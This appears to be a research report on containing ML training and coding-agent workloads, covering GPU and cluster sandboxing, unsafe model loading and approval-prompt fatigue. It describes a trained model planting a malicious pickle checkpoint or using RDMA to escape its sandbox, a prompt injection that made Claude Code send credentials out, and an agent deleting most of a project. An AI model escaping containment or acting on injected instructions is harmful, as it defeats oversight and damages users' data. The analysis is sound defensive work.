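All of these workloads ran on ordinary processors, so the results apply to the shell where the model edits files and runs tests, but not to training.

### GPUs

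In 2017, Babcock and colleagues named GPUs and clusters as the two main obstacles to building a container from existing tools. Work on a GPU tends to need much greater privileges than work on an ordinary processor, because two different kinds of chip have to cooperate. The GPU's driver has low-level access to the hardware, and its complexity gives an attacker many openings. Babcock and colleagues were unsure how to deal with this, but thought that checking and limiting the calls programs make to the GPU might help.

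gVisor's developers designed something close to that six years later. In gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), a program inside the sandbox sends its request to a stand-in for the GPU driver. The stand-in copies the request, along with any data structures it refers to, sends a fresh version to the real driver, and copies the answer back. Developers have to write code for each type of request, so any type that nobody has implemented can't get through. Most of the data doesn't take this path, because the program reads and writes the GPU's memory directly. Checking the requests should therefore add little to a long calculation.

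The approach ties the sandbox to particular driver versions. NVIDIA doesn't guarantee that the format of these requests will stay the same, so gVisor accepts only driver versions known to work, according to a comment in *nvproxy.go*, the source file for the stand-in. As of June 2023, gVisor (2023) had tested only some PyTorch workloads, on four models of GPU. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, which offers gVisor on Google's Kubernetes service, now supports newer models such as the H200 and B200. But it supports only two driver versions for each release of the service, and only programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's system for general computing on GPUs.

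If gVisor doesn't support a researcher's driver, CUDA returns an error, even though the same software runs on her workstation. The obvious fix is to run the job outside gVisor, but that exposes the host's kernel to whatever the job executes. Installing a supported driver fixes the error without removing the sandbox. If the cause is a request type missing from gVisor, a developer can add it.

GPU drivers cause version problems without gVisor too. Apptainer, a software-container system for research clusters, uses the host's driver libraries. Apptainer's *GPU Support (NVIDIA CUDA & AMD ROCm)* warns of errors when the container's basic C library is too much older than the host's, and sometimes when it is much newer. So a researcher who leaves a strict container because of a driver error may get a similar error outside it.

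The idea from 2017 has made GPUs usable inside a sandbox, but the driver still isn't safe to expose to a very capable model. gVisor's developers left it to the driver and hardware to isolate GPU workloads from one another. They also noted that NVIDIA publishes driver vulnerabilities in batches every three or four months, with too little detail to tell how many the stand-in would block. Google Cloud warns that gVisor doesn't protect against every NVIDIA driver vulnerability, though it does protect against flaws in the Linux kernel. It also advises against letting sandboxed workloads take turns on one GPU.

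A container can give a workload access to a GPU and keep its other limits. Docker's *GPU access* describes the `--gpus` flag, which exposes GPUs without the much broader permissions of `--privileged`. NVIDIA (2026) advertises an agent sandbox, OpenShell, that adds a GPU while still restricting file access and sending all outbound traffic through a proxy. This is the vendor's own description, but there is no technical reason to doubt it.

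### Virtual machines and encrypted GPUs

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it can run unusual software that fails in gVisor, but giving it access to a GPU is difficult. The usual method, passthrough, gives the whole device to the virtual machine, which then runs its own driver. Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* describes an experimental version for Docker's agent sandboxes. It needs a GPU that nothing else is using and driver modules built for the exact kernel inside the sandbox. If an upgrade changes that kernel, GPU workloads fail until somebody rebuilds the modules. The build script downloads the driver from NVIDIA, so a laboratory with isolated machines has to run the script elsewhere and copy the result across.

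MicroVMs are stripped-down virtual machines that start quickly. Amazon built Firecracker to run many short jobs side by side. It gives each guest only a few simple virtual devices so that there is less to attack, and its original design left out GPU passthrough. Kata Containers puts software containers inside small virtual machines. It can use different programs to run those machines, so its GPU support depends on the configuration. Google's microVM option uses Kata with a program called Cloud Hypervisor and doesn't support GPUs.

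| | gVisor on Google's service | MicroVM on Google's service |
|---|---|---|
| Start time | Under 0.2 seconds | About 1 to 2 seconds |
| Fixed overhead | Low base memory; the rest varies with the workload | A quarter of a processor core and 130 MiB of memory |
| Kernel features | A subset of Linux system calls | Full Linux kernel |
| GPUs | Some NVIDIA models | None |

The microVM's overhead applies to each pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs software. A thousand parallel sandboxes would use 250 processor cores and about 127 GiB of memory before the model ran any tests. The extra second or so of starting time may also matter for short exercises.

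Only part of the program-repair job needs a GPU, so the researcher can run the model's shell in a microVM without GPUs and leave the GPUs to the training software outside. A language model can't make system calls by itself; it produces text, and other software controls what is executed. The training software still has to handle that text safely. This split doesn't work if the model's task is to write GPU code, because that code needs a GPU to run.

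Confidential computing is another form of isolation, but it mostly protects a model from whoever controls the host. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, it encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPU so that the host can't be used to read the model's weights. It does not stop a model from misusing the connections that its own virtual machine allows. Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting and copying data on the way to the GPU, while calculations on the GPU run at close to normal speed. A job that loads its weights once and then computes for hours should slow down little, but one that keeps moving data between the processor and the GPU may slow down much more.

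This mode also turns off the GPU's performance counters, so profilers stop working. NVIDIA provides a development mode that restores the counters but removes the protection. A researcher could profile in that mode with dummy weights, then switch back for the real run.

### Clusters

When a training job outgrows one machine, its GPUs must constantly exchange results. Babcock and colleagues expected a container for such a job to cover many machines in one data centre. The machines would be able to reach each other but not the internet, and each would run a trusted enforcer beside the untrusted process. None of the sandboxing tools they knew of had been made for this, so they thought most would be unsuitable or need a lot of careful adaptation.

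On NVIDIA hardware, the exchange usually goes through a library called NCCL. It works over ordinary network connections but runs best with remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads and writes another machine's memory without involving either operating system. Because RDMA traffic bypasses the kernel, a firewall on the host doesn't filter it, so the security team has to restrict the network itself, for instance by wiring the machines in the job to a switch that connects to nothing else.

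Red Hat (2025) measured how much an isolated network can reduce performance. The default network in OpenShift, its version of Kubernetes, passes traffic between workloads through a layer of software. On a cluster with L40S GPUs, adding separate virtual network cards raised performance by up to 132% in a test with eight machines. On faster H100 GPUs, replacing those virtual cards with SR-IOV, which gives a workload its own slice of a physical card, tripled training speed. Adding RDMA then increased speed only slightly for the model Red Hat tested, though Red Hat considers it critical for larger models.

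A security team that kept everything on the default network could therefore leave expensive GPUs mostly idle. But if the team moves the traffic to another network, the default network's firewall rules won't automatically apply there. DRANET's *MPI Operator on GKE and GPUDirect RDMA* shows a fairly narrow way to grant access to the faster hardware. Each worker claims one dedicated RDMA card along with its GPU, so it doesn't need access to all the devices on the machine.

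A firewall between the machines often makes a job hang with no error. AMD's *Troubleshooting for common GPU cluster networking issues* lists disabling the firewall as one solution for jobs that hang when they use RCCL, the equivalent of NCCL for AMD's GPUs. NVIDIA's guide to training on two machines has users open a single port instead. NCCL also picks other ports, and NVIDIA's *Networking Troubleshooting* explains how to confine them to a range, such as 50000 to 51000, and open only that range. The sample rule doesn't restrict which machines may connect. In a container, it should allow only the machines in the job.

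gVisor now supports RDMA as well, which would have answered part of the worry from 2017. gVisor's *RDMA Support* describes a second stand-in, this time for the network card's driver, and gives NCCL training across several machines as an example of its use. It covers only two families of card, requires version 5.12 or later of the host's kernel, and can't yet handle the common Kubernetes arrangement in which the RDMA devices belong to one software container within a pod. Google's sandbox service still lists RDMA as unsupported. A laboratory that runs its own machines may be able to use the feature, while one that rents Google's service would have to ask for it.

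Virtual machines also interfere with fast communication inside a single computer. When it can, NCCL sends data directly from one GPU to another, or from a GPU to a network card. On a host with virtual machines, these transfers need to go through a checkpoint called the IOMMU, which stops a device that belongs to one virtual machine from writing into another's memory. A hardware feature called PCI Access Control Services (ACS) sends them there. According to NVIDIA's *GPU troubleshooting*, this detour can make communication much slower or cause it to hang. NVIDIA advises turning ACS off on machines without virtual machines, which on some systems means disabling the IOMMU.

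That advice doesn't help someone who needs the virtual machine. In *IOMMU 4 NVIDIA GPUs with NCCL*, Stratton described a virtual machine with four GPUs that worked until he tried to train with NCCL. He found the recommendation to disable the IOMMU but couldn't follow it, because he needed the IOMMU to pass the GPUs through. NVIDIA's solution for virtual machines is Address Translation Services (ATS), which lets a network card look up its permitted addresses in advance and then send data directly. NVIDIA's recommended settings still check where each transfer comes from and redirect ordinary transfers, but they let transfers with an already translated address go straight through. The host then relies on the card to use only translated addresses that it was given.

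Software updates have removed some conflicts without any change to security. Since version 2.24, NCCL has by default used a newer kind of shared memory on systems with recent CUDA software. This method depends on NUMA support, which tells a program which memory is closest to each processor, but Docker disables that support by default. NVIDIA's *Runtime and MPI issues* explains that from version 2.26.5 NCCL detects the problem and returns to the older method. A researcher with a slightly older version has to change a setting or grant an extra capability. Updating the library would be simpler and would not need the security team's approval.

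Some cluster limits aren't worth keeping for containment, such as a low limit on open files and connections. According to NVIDIA, a job with 144 processes may need more than 32,000 of these per process, and only an administrator can raise the hard limit. Raising it lets a faulty job use up more of the machine's resources, but doesn't give a model access to anything new.

### A two-node fine-tuning job

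Suppose the researcher now fine-tunes her program-repair model with PyTorch on two machines joined by a fast cable. She starts with Docker's defaults and the `--gpus` flag. The container allows no outbound access, and a firewall separates the machines.

The first run stops when it tries to download the model. At her request, the security team mounts a read-only copy, and she turns on the offline setting. On the second run, a data-loading worker crashes with a bus error, so she raises the shared-memory limit to eight gigabytes. On the third, both machines start and then wait for each other indefinitely. The security team opens port 29500, which the processes use to first connect, and a fixed range of ports for NCCL, but only between these two machines.

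Training now works but seems slow, the same situation described in the developer-forum post on two DGX Spark machines, small desktop computers from NVIDIA. The job gave correct results, but NCCL had fallen back from RDMA to ordinary connections without a warning, and the change appeared only in NCCL's detailed log. The software container had access to the host's network but not to the RDMA device files, which Linux treats separately. Once the container had five of these files and IPC_LOCK, a capability that lets a program hold memory in place for the card, the machines exchanged data at 179.54 gigabits per second, above the minimum of 175 that NVIDIA's setup script requires.

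Our researcher should check whether she needs this permission before she asks for it. The post gives no speed for the slower route, and in Red Hat's test, RDMA added little at one model size. If her job spends most of its time on the model's test runs, a faster link between the GPUs will barely matter. She can profile the job to find out, but profiling also fails with "permission denied" until the container is given CAP_PERFMON.

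| Need | Minimal permission | Broad setting | What the broad setting also exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Read-only local copy | Open internet access | Any outside machine, in both directions |
| Data-loading workers | `--shm-size=8g` | `--ipc=host` | Shared memory of other workloads on the host |
| Contact between machines | One port and a fixed range, for two addresses | No firewall, or `--network=host` | Other services on the host and its network |
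| RDMA | Named device files and IPC_LOCK | `--privileged` | All the host's devices, including its disks |
| Profiling | CAP_PERFMON | SYS_ADMIN with the filter off | Administrative powers and every blocked system call |
| Attaching a debugger | SYS_PTRACE, for the training software only | `--privileged` | As for RDMA |

The flag `--privileged` would have got RDMA, the profiler and the debugger working in a few seconds. It grants every capability, gives access to all the host's devices and turns off the Seccomp filter. With those powers, a command from the model could mount the host's disk and rewrite anything on it, including the container's own settings. The flag would not have enlarged the shared memory, opened the firewall or fetched the model, so a researcher who began with it would probably have added `--ipc=host` and `--network=host` too.

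The forum author was careful about devices and capabilities but used both of those flags too. That is reasonable for two desktop machines with one owner and no untrusted code. In the researcher's job, the flags would let anything inside the software container reach whatever the host can reach, so she should replace them with the private shared memory and the narrow firewall rule.

Only the training software needs even these minimal permissions. The model's shell runs in its own sandbox and needs only the faulty program and its tests. If she put the shell in the training software's container to avoid setting up a second one, the model's commands could also use the RDMA devices, giving them a connection to the other machine that bypasses the firewall.

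## Do practitioners switch protections off when code breaks?

A researcher whose profiler fails in a software container can add one permission, or she can use `--privileged` and remove most of the container's barriers. Nobody seems to have counted how often people choose `--privileged`. The best evidence on such choices comes from software that loads shared models, where both the model files and the loading code are public. Files in a common model format can run hidden commands, and in 2025 PyTorch began to block these commands by default. Most public models still loaded, but the change broke some working programs, and the maintainers of several libraries responded by turning the block off.

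### How opening a model file can run code

A trained model consists mostly of numbers called weights. To share it, a developer has to serialise it, which means turning the objects in a program's memory into a file that somebody else can load. Python's built-in tool for this is pickle, and PyTorch's save function uses it.

A pickle file is a small program that Python runs when somebody loads the file. Some of its instructions import a function installed on the computer, and others call that function with arguments from the file. This lets pickle rebuild almost any Python object. It also lets whoever wrote the file import `os.system`, which runs operating-system commands, and pass it a command that deletes the user's files. The command runs while the file is loading, before the user has tried the model. The Python documentation warns that the `pickle` module "is not secure" and tells readers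 to load only data they trust. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have found pickle models on Hugging Face that steal passwords or give an attacker remote control of the machine.

In a container, the attack could also come from the model being trained. If the program-repair model's shell can write to the folder where the training software saves checkpoints (copies of the model made during training), the model could replace one with a pickle file that contains commands. Those commands would run outside the sandbox, with the researcher's permissions, when the software next loaded the checkpoint. Safe loading is therefore a security-critical limit in such a set-up.

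Safetensors, a file format that Hugging Face released in 2022, stores no executable code. A file contains a header that describes each tensor, followed by the raw numbers, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). The recipient needs separate code for the model's architecture, which determines how to use those numbers.

PyTorch's weights-only loading keeps the pickle format but accepts only the functions needed to rebuild tensors and a few simple types of data. PyTorch's documentation says that the loader can't import anything else on the fly. If a file uses another function, loading stops with an error. GitLab's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* describes a flaw that let a malicious file corrupt memory, and possibly run code, even with weights-only loading on.

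### What broke in PyTorch 2.6

Weights-only loading had been available since 2022, but users had to turn it on. PyTorch began warning in version 2.4 that it would become the default, and made the switch in version 2.6. PyTorch (2025) announced the change that January as a security improvement that would break some existing code. From then on, programs that didn't specify a loading method used weights-only loading.

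Files that held only plain tensors still loaded, but files that held a saved whole model object did not, and neither did many that contained arrays from NumPy, a widely used numerical library. In the notice, *BC-Breaking Change*, PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki told users to set `weights_only=False` for whole models and, for most other files, to keep adding missing functions to the permitted list until the file loaded.

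The error message in PyTorch 2.6's source code lists the same two remedies, starting with the broad one, which is to load the file with `weights_only=False`. According to the message, this "will likely succeed" but could run arbitrary code, so users should do it only with a file from a trusted source. The narrow remedy can take several attempts. In the forum thread *UnpicklingError when loading a trained model*, a user had already permitted one NumPy function and still got the error.

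PyTorch's *Miscellaneous Environment Variables* lists an even broader fix, a setting that restores the old default for every loading call that doesn't specify a method. It also lists a setting that does the opposite, forcing safe loading even where the code asks for unsafe loading. A security team could turn on this second setting throughout a container, though a researcher who controls her own environment variables could turn it off again.

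Kellas and colleagues estimated how many models the new default would block. In March 2025 they looked at 16,661 Hugging Face repositories (folders where developers publish models), each with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 44.9% contained pickle files, and 4,553 offered only pickle files. The researchers took the 1,500 most popular of those 4,553 and managed to analyse 1,426. They compared the functions each file called with PyTorch's list of permitted functions.

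Weights-only loading would reject at least one model in 219 repositories, or 15.4%. If the less popular pickle-only repositories failed at the same rate, the total would be about 700, or 4% of all the popular repositories. Just 36 functions caused all the rejections in the sample, many of them from major libraries such as NumPy. Permitting the harmless ones would probably have prevented many of the rejections.

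The 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month, although automated systems that repeatedly fetch the same file probably account for part of that. The study therefore shows that the new default gave many users a reason to disable safe loading, but it didn't measure how many did.

### How maintainers and users responded

Kellas and colleagues write that library maintainers disable weights-only loading for convenience and under pressure from users. Their one example is flair, a text-processing library whose loading function turns the check off because flair's models need functions that PyTorch doesn't permit. One of those models has had more than a million downloads. Someone who follows its instructions never sees PyTorch's warning and may not know there was a decision to make.

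Other projects made similar changes. A contributor, vviitani-amd, proposed adding `weights_only=False` to the loading calls in fairseq, a toolkit for training language models, so that it would work as before. Nix's package maintainers did the same to a library for saving training progress, in *python3Packages.torchsnapshot*. The maintainers of Transformers, Hugging Face's main model library, chose the narrow remedy. *Add safe_globals to resume training on PyTorch 2.6* permits some NumPy objects only while the library loads a checkpoint to resume training.

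These anecdotes don't show which remedy is more common, but they do show that a single maintainer can make the choice for everyone who uses a library. That can also help security, since Transformers users got the narrow fix without having to understand it. But restrictions are hard to write. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites a study in which 25% of the projects examined had built their own insecure restrictions for pickle.

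Some users keep the old behaviour by not upgrading. In *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a user who had to stay on that version tried to copy the security fixes into it and got a series of errors. The user was told that this made little sense for such an old version, and that the flaw mattered only to people who load untrusted models. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, found a hint that users of Keras, another machine-learning library, also stay on old versions. After version 3.9.0 brought critical security fixes, versions from 2023 still had far more downloads than most newer ones. However, download counts can't distinguish people who rejected the update from old scripts that nobody has changed.

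Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. They showed participants four short scripts and asked how comfortable they would feel using each one to load a shared model. They did not reveal that the study was about security.

| Setting in the script | Average comfort, out of 10 | Worried about code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 83.0% |
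| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 15.1% |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 52.8% |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 24.5% |

Nearly half the participants did not report worrying about code execution when PyTorch's check was off. The researchers suggest that the setting's name may be partly responsible. `weights_only=False` sounds like a request for the rest of the file, while Keras's `safe_mode=False` makes it clear that the user is giving up some safety. The survey was small and asked about feelings, so it doesn't show what participants do at work. Their confidence in Keras was also partly misplaced, because the researchers found ways to run code despite its safe mode.

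Once the check is off, users depend on scanners that look for suspicious files. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested PickleScan, one of the scanners that Hugging Face uses, and found that it flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. A user who has seen several false alarms has less reason to heed the next one.

### Trusting remote code

Safetensors leaves out the architecture, so a model with an unusual design still needs code to define it. Some developers put that code in Python files next to the weights in the repository. Transformers doesn't run these files by default, and a model that depends on them won't load until the user turns this protection off by setting `trust_remote_code=True`. The code then runs with all the user's permissions.

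*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. The researchers identified these repositories partly by common file names, so some of the models may work without the flag. Developers added more such repositories over time, with a peak of 4,898 in April 2025. None of the five model-sharing platforms in the study fully sandboxes the code as it loads. Like the pickle count, the 1.74% figure shows how often users have a reason to lower a protection.

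Siddiq and colleagues sorted about 600 online discussions to learn what developers thought of the flag. Some people complained that it had no effect when they loaded a model through another interface, or that their hosting service restricted remote code. Others believed that it only let the library read a model's description. Some didn't want to set the flag at all, so they copied repositories, edited the model files by hand or patched the library instead.

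That last group did extra work to keep a protection on, the opposite of what the researcher who plugged in her phone did. The result isn't necessarily safer, because someone who copies the code without reading it still runs the same code. The discussions also over-represent people with a problem or a strong opinion, and the two researchers who selected them agreed only moderately on which were relevant. The discussions are therefore better evidence of what people complain about than of how common each complaint is.

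Hugging Face eventually stopped letting users choose to run dataset scripts, which were Python scripts that came with some datasets and prepared them for use. It first disabled the online preview for these datasets because people were abusing it, according to a staff reply in *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*. Version 4.0.0 of its datasets library then removed support for the scripts, along with the flag that allowed them, and programs that relied on them stopped with an error.

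Users on the company's forum shared two solutions. In *Dataset scripts are no longer supported*, the quick workaround was to install a version older than 4.0.0, which restores script support but loses every later security fix. In *Cannot load Conll2003*, the first suggestion was to use a converted copy of the dataset that needs no script. The user only had to change the dataset's name in one line, which is less work than downgrading. Two threads are too few to show which solution most people chose, but the second was possible only because someone had already converted the data.

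The flag still exists for models, but it hasn't always worked. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5241* describes a flaw that let a malicious LightGlue model run its own code even when the user had set the flag to `False`, because the model's configuration overrode the user's choice. According to DepScope, a site that collects release notes, Transformers later removed remote code from its LightGlue support and now loads the model through built-in code, so users no longer need the flag for LightGlue.

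### Why safetensors spread

Many people have switched to safetensors, the safer option. By April 2026 it was the default format for distributing models on Hugging Face. Qin and colleagues found pickle files in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. That is far below the 44.9% from March 2025, but the earlier figure covers popular repositories of every age, so the gap doesn't show how fast developers changed their habits. The 9.3% figure does suggest that most people who publish a new model can manage without pickle.

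One reason is that the change took little work. Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, studied 1,032 repositories that were older than safetensors and still active in 2024. Their owners had added safetensors files 418 times, and 95.7% of these additions were conversions by Hugging Face's automatic tool, which makes the new file and proposes it to the owner, who only has to approve it.

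Safetensors files also load faster. One developer in the study told another that the point was "not so much in the 'precaution'" as in the speed. Most security measures that office workers evade slow them down and mainly benefit their employer, whereas this one saved its users time.

Even so, owners left 83.5% of the tool's proposals open. Anyone can request a conversion of someone else's public model, so many owners may have had no interest in the change. Others objected, for example because the converted models crashed or performed worse. The share of proposals accepted rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024.

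Of the repositories that converted, 98.7% kept the old file as well. This probably made the conversion easier to accept, because programs that expected the old file continued to work, but it also left the unsafe file available to anyone whose software still opens it. A laboratory that converted its own checkpoints would eventually have to delete the old ones, or the program-repair model could still tamper with them.

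PyTorch's new default had a different advantage because most files already complied with it, including those in 84.6% of the pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues analysed. Developers whose files didn't comply were warned over two versions. There are no reports of widespread disabling, but nobody has counted the programs that now set `weights_only=False`. The best reason to think disabling was limited is that most users would never have seen the error.

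### Privileged software containers and SELinux

The evidence is much thinner for the barriers around a running program. *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (2026) found at least one misconfiguration in 98.0% of the packaged programs it examined. Hösl (2026), in *Closing the Gap*, analysed 11,470 Dockerfiles, the scripts from which Docker builds those packages, at one industrial company and found a security misconfiguration in 99% of them.

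Neither study is specific to machine learning, and neither shows that anybody switched a protection off. One of the most common findings on Docker Hub was software that runs as root, the administrator's account, which is the default unless the developer chooses a different one. Another was a missing health check, which has more to do with reliability than security.

The studies also couldn't have detected whether users switched these protections off, which is the choice that matters most here. Users set `--privileged` when they start a software container, and SELinux, a Linux feature that restricts what each program may access, is a setting of the host machine. Neither choice appears in the package or the Dockerfile. No sound study seems to have measured how often machine-learning teams use privileged software containers or disable SELinux. Forum users recommend broad fixes such as the `--ipc=host`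 flag, but we don't know how many people follow that advice.

### Evidence from AI laboratories

No published survey or interview study appears to have asked staff at AI laboratories whether they bypass containment. The closest thing to direct evidence is two lines of source code in PyTorch 2.6, the release that introduced the safer default. They keep the old, unsafe default when PyTorch is running as part of fbcode, the internal code base of Meta, which created PyTorch.

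Developers wrote this exception into public code on purpose, so it isn't a workaround. It doesn't prove that Meta loads files carelessly, because its engineers may mostly open files that colleagues made, and they can still turn on safe loading in any program. A plausible explanation is that the new default would have broken too much internal code at once. If so, a large laboratory had the same compatibility problem as everybody else and dealt with it by postponing the protection.

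Files from colleagues aren't always safe either. In the notice about the new default, mikaylagawarecki cited an attack at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, in which an intern disrupted large training runs, partly by hiding malicious code in checkpoints. The intern was sabotaging the work, so the case doesn't show how often researchers bypass limits to get theirs done. But it undercuts the assumption that a laboratory can skip safe loading for checkpoints made in-house.

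When a protection breaks their code, skilled open-source developers sometimes remove it for everyone who uses their software. Laboratory researchers use many of the same libraries and see the same error messages, so it would be surprising if none of them ever removed a protection. But open-source practice doesn't show how often they do. The rate could be lower in laboratories, which can force safe loading on all their machines, monitor the settings of every job and pay engineers to convert old files. Open-source maintainers have no security department to answer to, and they hear from users who want their programs to work again. The rate could also be higher, because laboratory researchers may be under more pressure to finish a run and some administer their own machines.

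A laboratory that discovered such a bypass would have legal and commercial reasons to keep quiet about it, so the lack of reported cases is not reassuring. Any large laboratory could work out the missing figures from its own records by counting the loading calls that set `weights_only=False` and the jobs that start with `--privileged`, then checking whether either number jumps after a new restriction takes effect.

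## What happens when a sandbox asks for approval too often?

A container that runs every library a researcher needs can still be too much trouble to use. Babcock and colleagues warned about burdensome configuration. With AI agents, much of that burden now reaches users as a series of approval prompts, which require a person to permit an action before software carries it out. After many prompts, people tend to approve whatever appears or switch to a mode without prompts. Security staff may come to treat alarms the same way.

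Nobody could approve all of the program-repair model's commands by hand. But the researcher may also use a coding agent to edit her training scripts and start jobs on the cluster. This agent has her access rights, so a bad command could delete her checkpoints or open the firewall. Most of the evidence on approval prompts comes from agents like this one.

### Repeated warnings

The problem is older than AI. People pay less attention to a signal the more often they encounter it, an effect known as habituation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research that found this effect with repeated security warnings. Studies of Android phones found that users paid limited attention to permission requests and often didn't understand them.

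A coding agent's approval prompts are harder to judge than a phone app's. A phone app requests access to a few familiar things, such as the camera or the user's location. An agent chooses its commands as it goes, so the user has to work out what each one does and whether the task requires it.

With per-action approval, the agent proposes a command, and the program that runs the agent checks it against rules that allow some commands and refuse others. The program shows the rest to the user, who can refuse, approve once, or approve and stop being asked about that kind of request. The program runs approved commands and returns the output to the agent, which proposes the next one. When Anthropic, an AI company, launched its coding agent Claude Code, the agent could read files freely but needed approval to change them, run shell commands or use the network.

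An approval prompt may not contain enough information for a good decision. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files and found uninformative prompts in 31. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever code the script contains.

### What users do with the prompts

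Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates don't by themselves prove carelessness, because if one command in 5,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.98% of them.

Anthropic also reports a more direct test, in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

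The testers were not working on their own projects, and some may have assumed that nothing in the test environment could do real harm. People guarding their own data may well do better than 13.6%. Anthropic also had an interest in a low figure, because it published the result to explain why it was making an automated reviewer the default. The decline within sessions is harder to attribute to low stakes, because the testers had equally little at stake from the first prompt to the last. Habituation would explain the decline, but it could also have appeared if the people with the longest sessions were less careful from the start.

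Independent surveys also find that many people approve actions without much scrutiny. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners, then surveyed 107 others about permissions. Of those surveyed, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of working faster.

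Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading passwords. They found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was almost as high, at 61%, among developers who carefully checked the code an agent wrote. It was 70% among those who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, and 43% among those who didn't. That gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, but the results suggest that more warnings about the danger wouldn't fix the problem.

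Some people turn the prompts off. Claude Code has a setting for this called `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has one called `danger-full-access`, which also removes the sandbox's file and network limits. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permissions.

Others write rules so broad that few prompts remain. About half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any Python command, which amounts to allowing nearly everything. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had a similar rule. One settings file there always allowed a command that started Codex again with no approvals.

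In 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the user had let actions run without approval. One user of Cursor, another coding tool, turned off its delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. People rarely report sessions where nothing went wrong, so we can't tell from these cases how risky it is to skip approval prompts.

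Some users who approve actions without checking each one may be watching the work as a whole instead. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that experienced users let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. Supervising this way takes attention and skill, and it gets harder when several agents run at once. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers said they logged or audited what their agents did.

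### A fixed boundary

One alternative is a sandbox that never asks for approval. An administrator decides in advance which folders and network addresses an agent can reach, and the agent acts freely within those limits. Nobody can grant an exception during the session.

The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran in a virtual machine and had access only to the folders the user had chosen. Anthropic didn't expect office workers to be able to judge shell commands, so it avoided a design that depended on their judgement.

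A fixed boundary can also stop attacks that fool both the user and the agent. In an exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine instructions. One step told the agent to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address, and it did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A reviewer checking whether the user had requested this would have found it in her prompt. Blocking the connection or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach would have stopped the theft whatever the prompt said.

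Deciding where to put the sandbox's boundary is difficult. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports of sandboxes that fitted the work badly. Some blocked test suites, software builds or GPUs, while others left valuable files exposed inside the boundary. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) likewise says that a sandbox in which commands run freely keeps the agent within limits only if somebody has configured it correctly.

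Files can also leave a sandbox through an address it permits. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to function, so its boundary allowed that traffic. An outside researcher showed that instructions in a malicious file in the user's folder could get Claude to upload other files to those servers, using an access key for the attacker's account. The boundary allowed the upload, as designed, because it checked only where requests were going. Anthropic fixed this by also checking which account each request used.

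Users may not want to set the boundary themselves. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 35 people without software backgrounds set four rules for an AI assistant, covering spending, sending information, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which left most decisions until the assistant was running. In a laboratory, the security team would probably have to set the boundary and keep it up to date.

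### Approval only at the boundary

A less rigid design lets the agent work freely inside the boundary and requires approval only when the agent needs to go outside it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes an optional sandbox for Claude Code that lets the agent edit files and run commands in the current project without asking. If a command needs a file or an internet address outside the sandbox's limits, the user gets a prompt. According to Anthropic, the sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%.

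The remaining prompts can still take a lot of time to answer. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues report that 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 needed to leave it. At ten seconds per request, people would spend two hours answering them. Many were for routine network calls or simple scripts.

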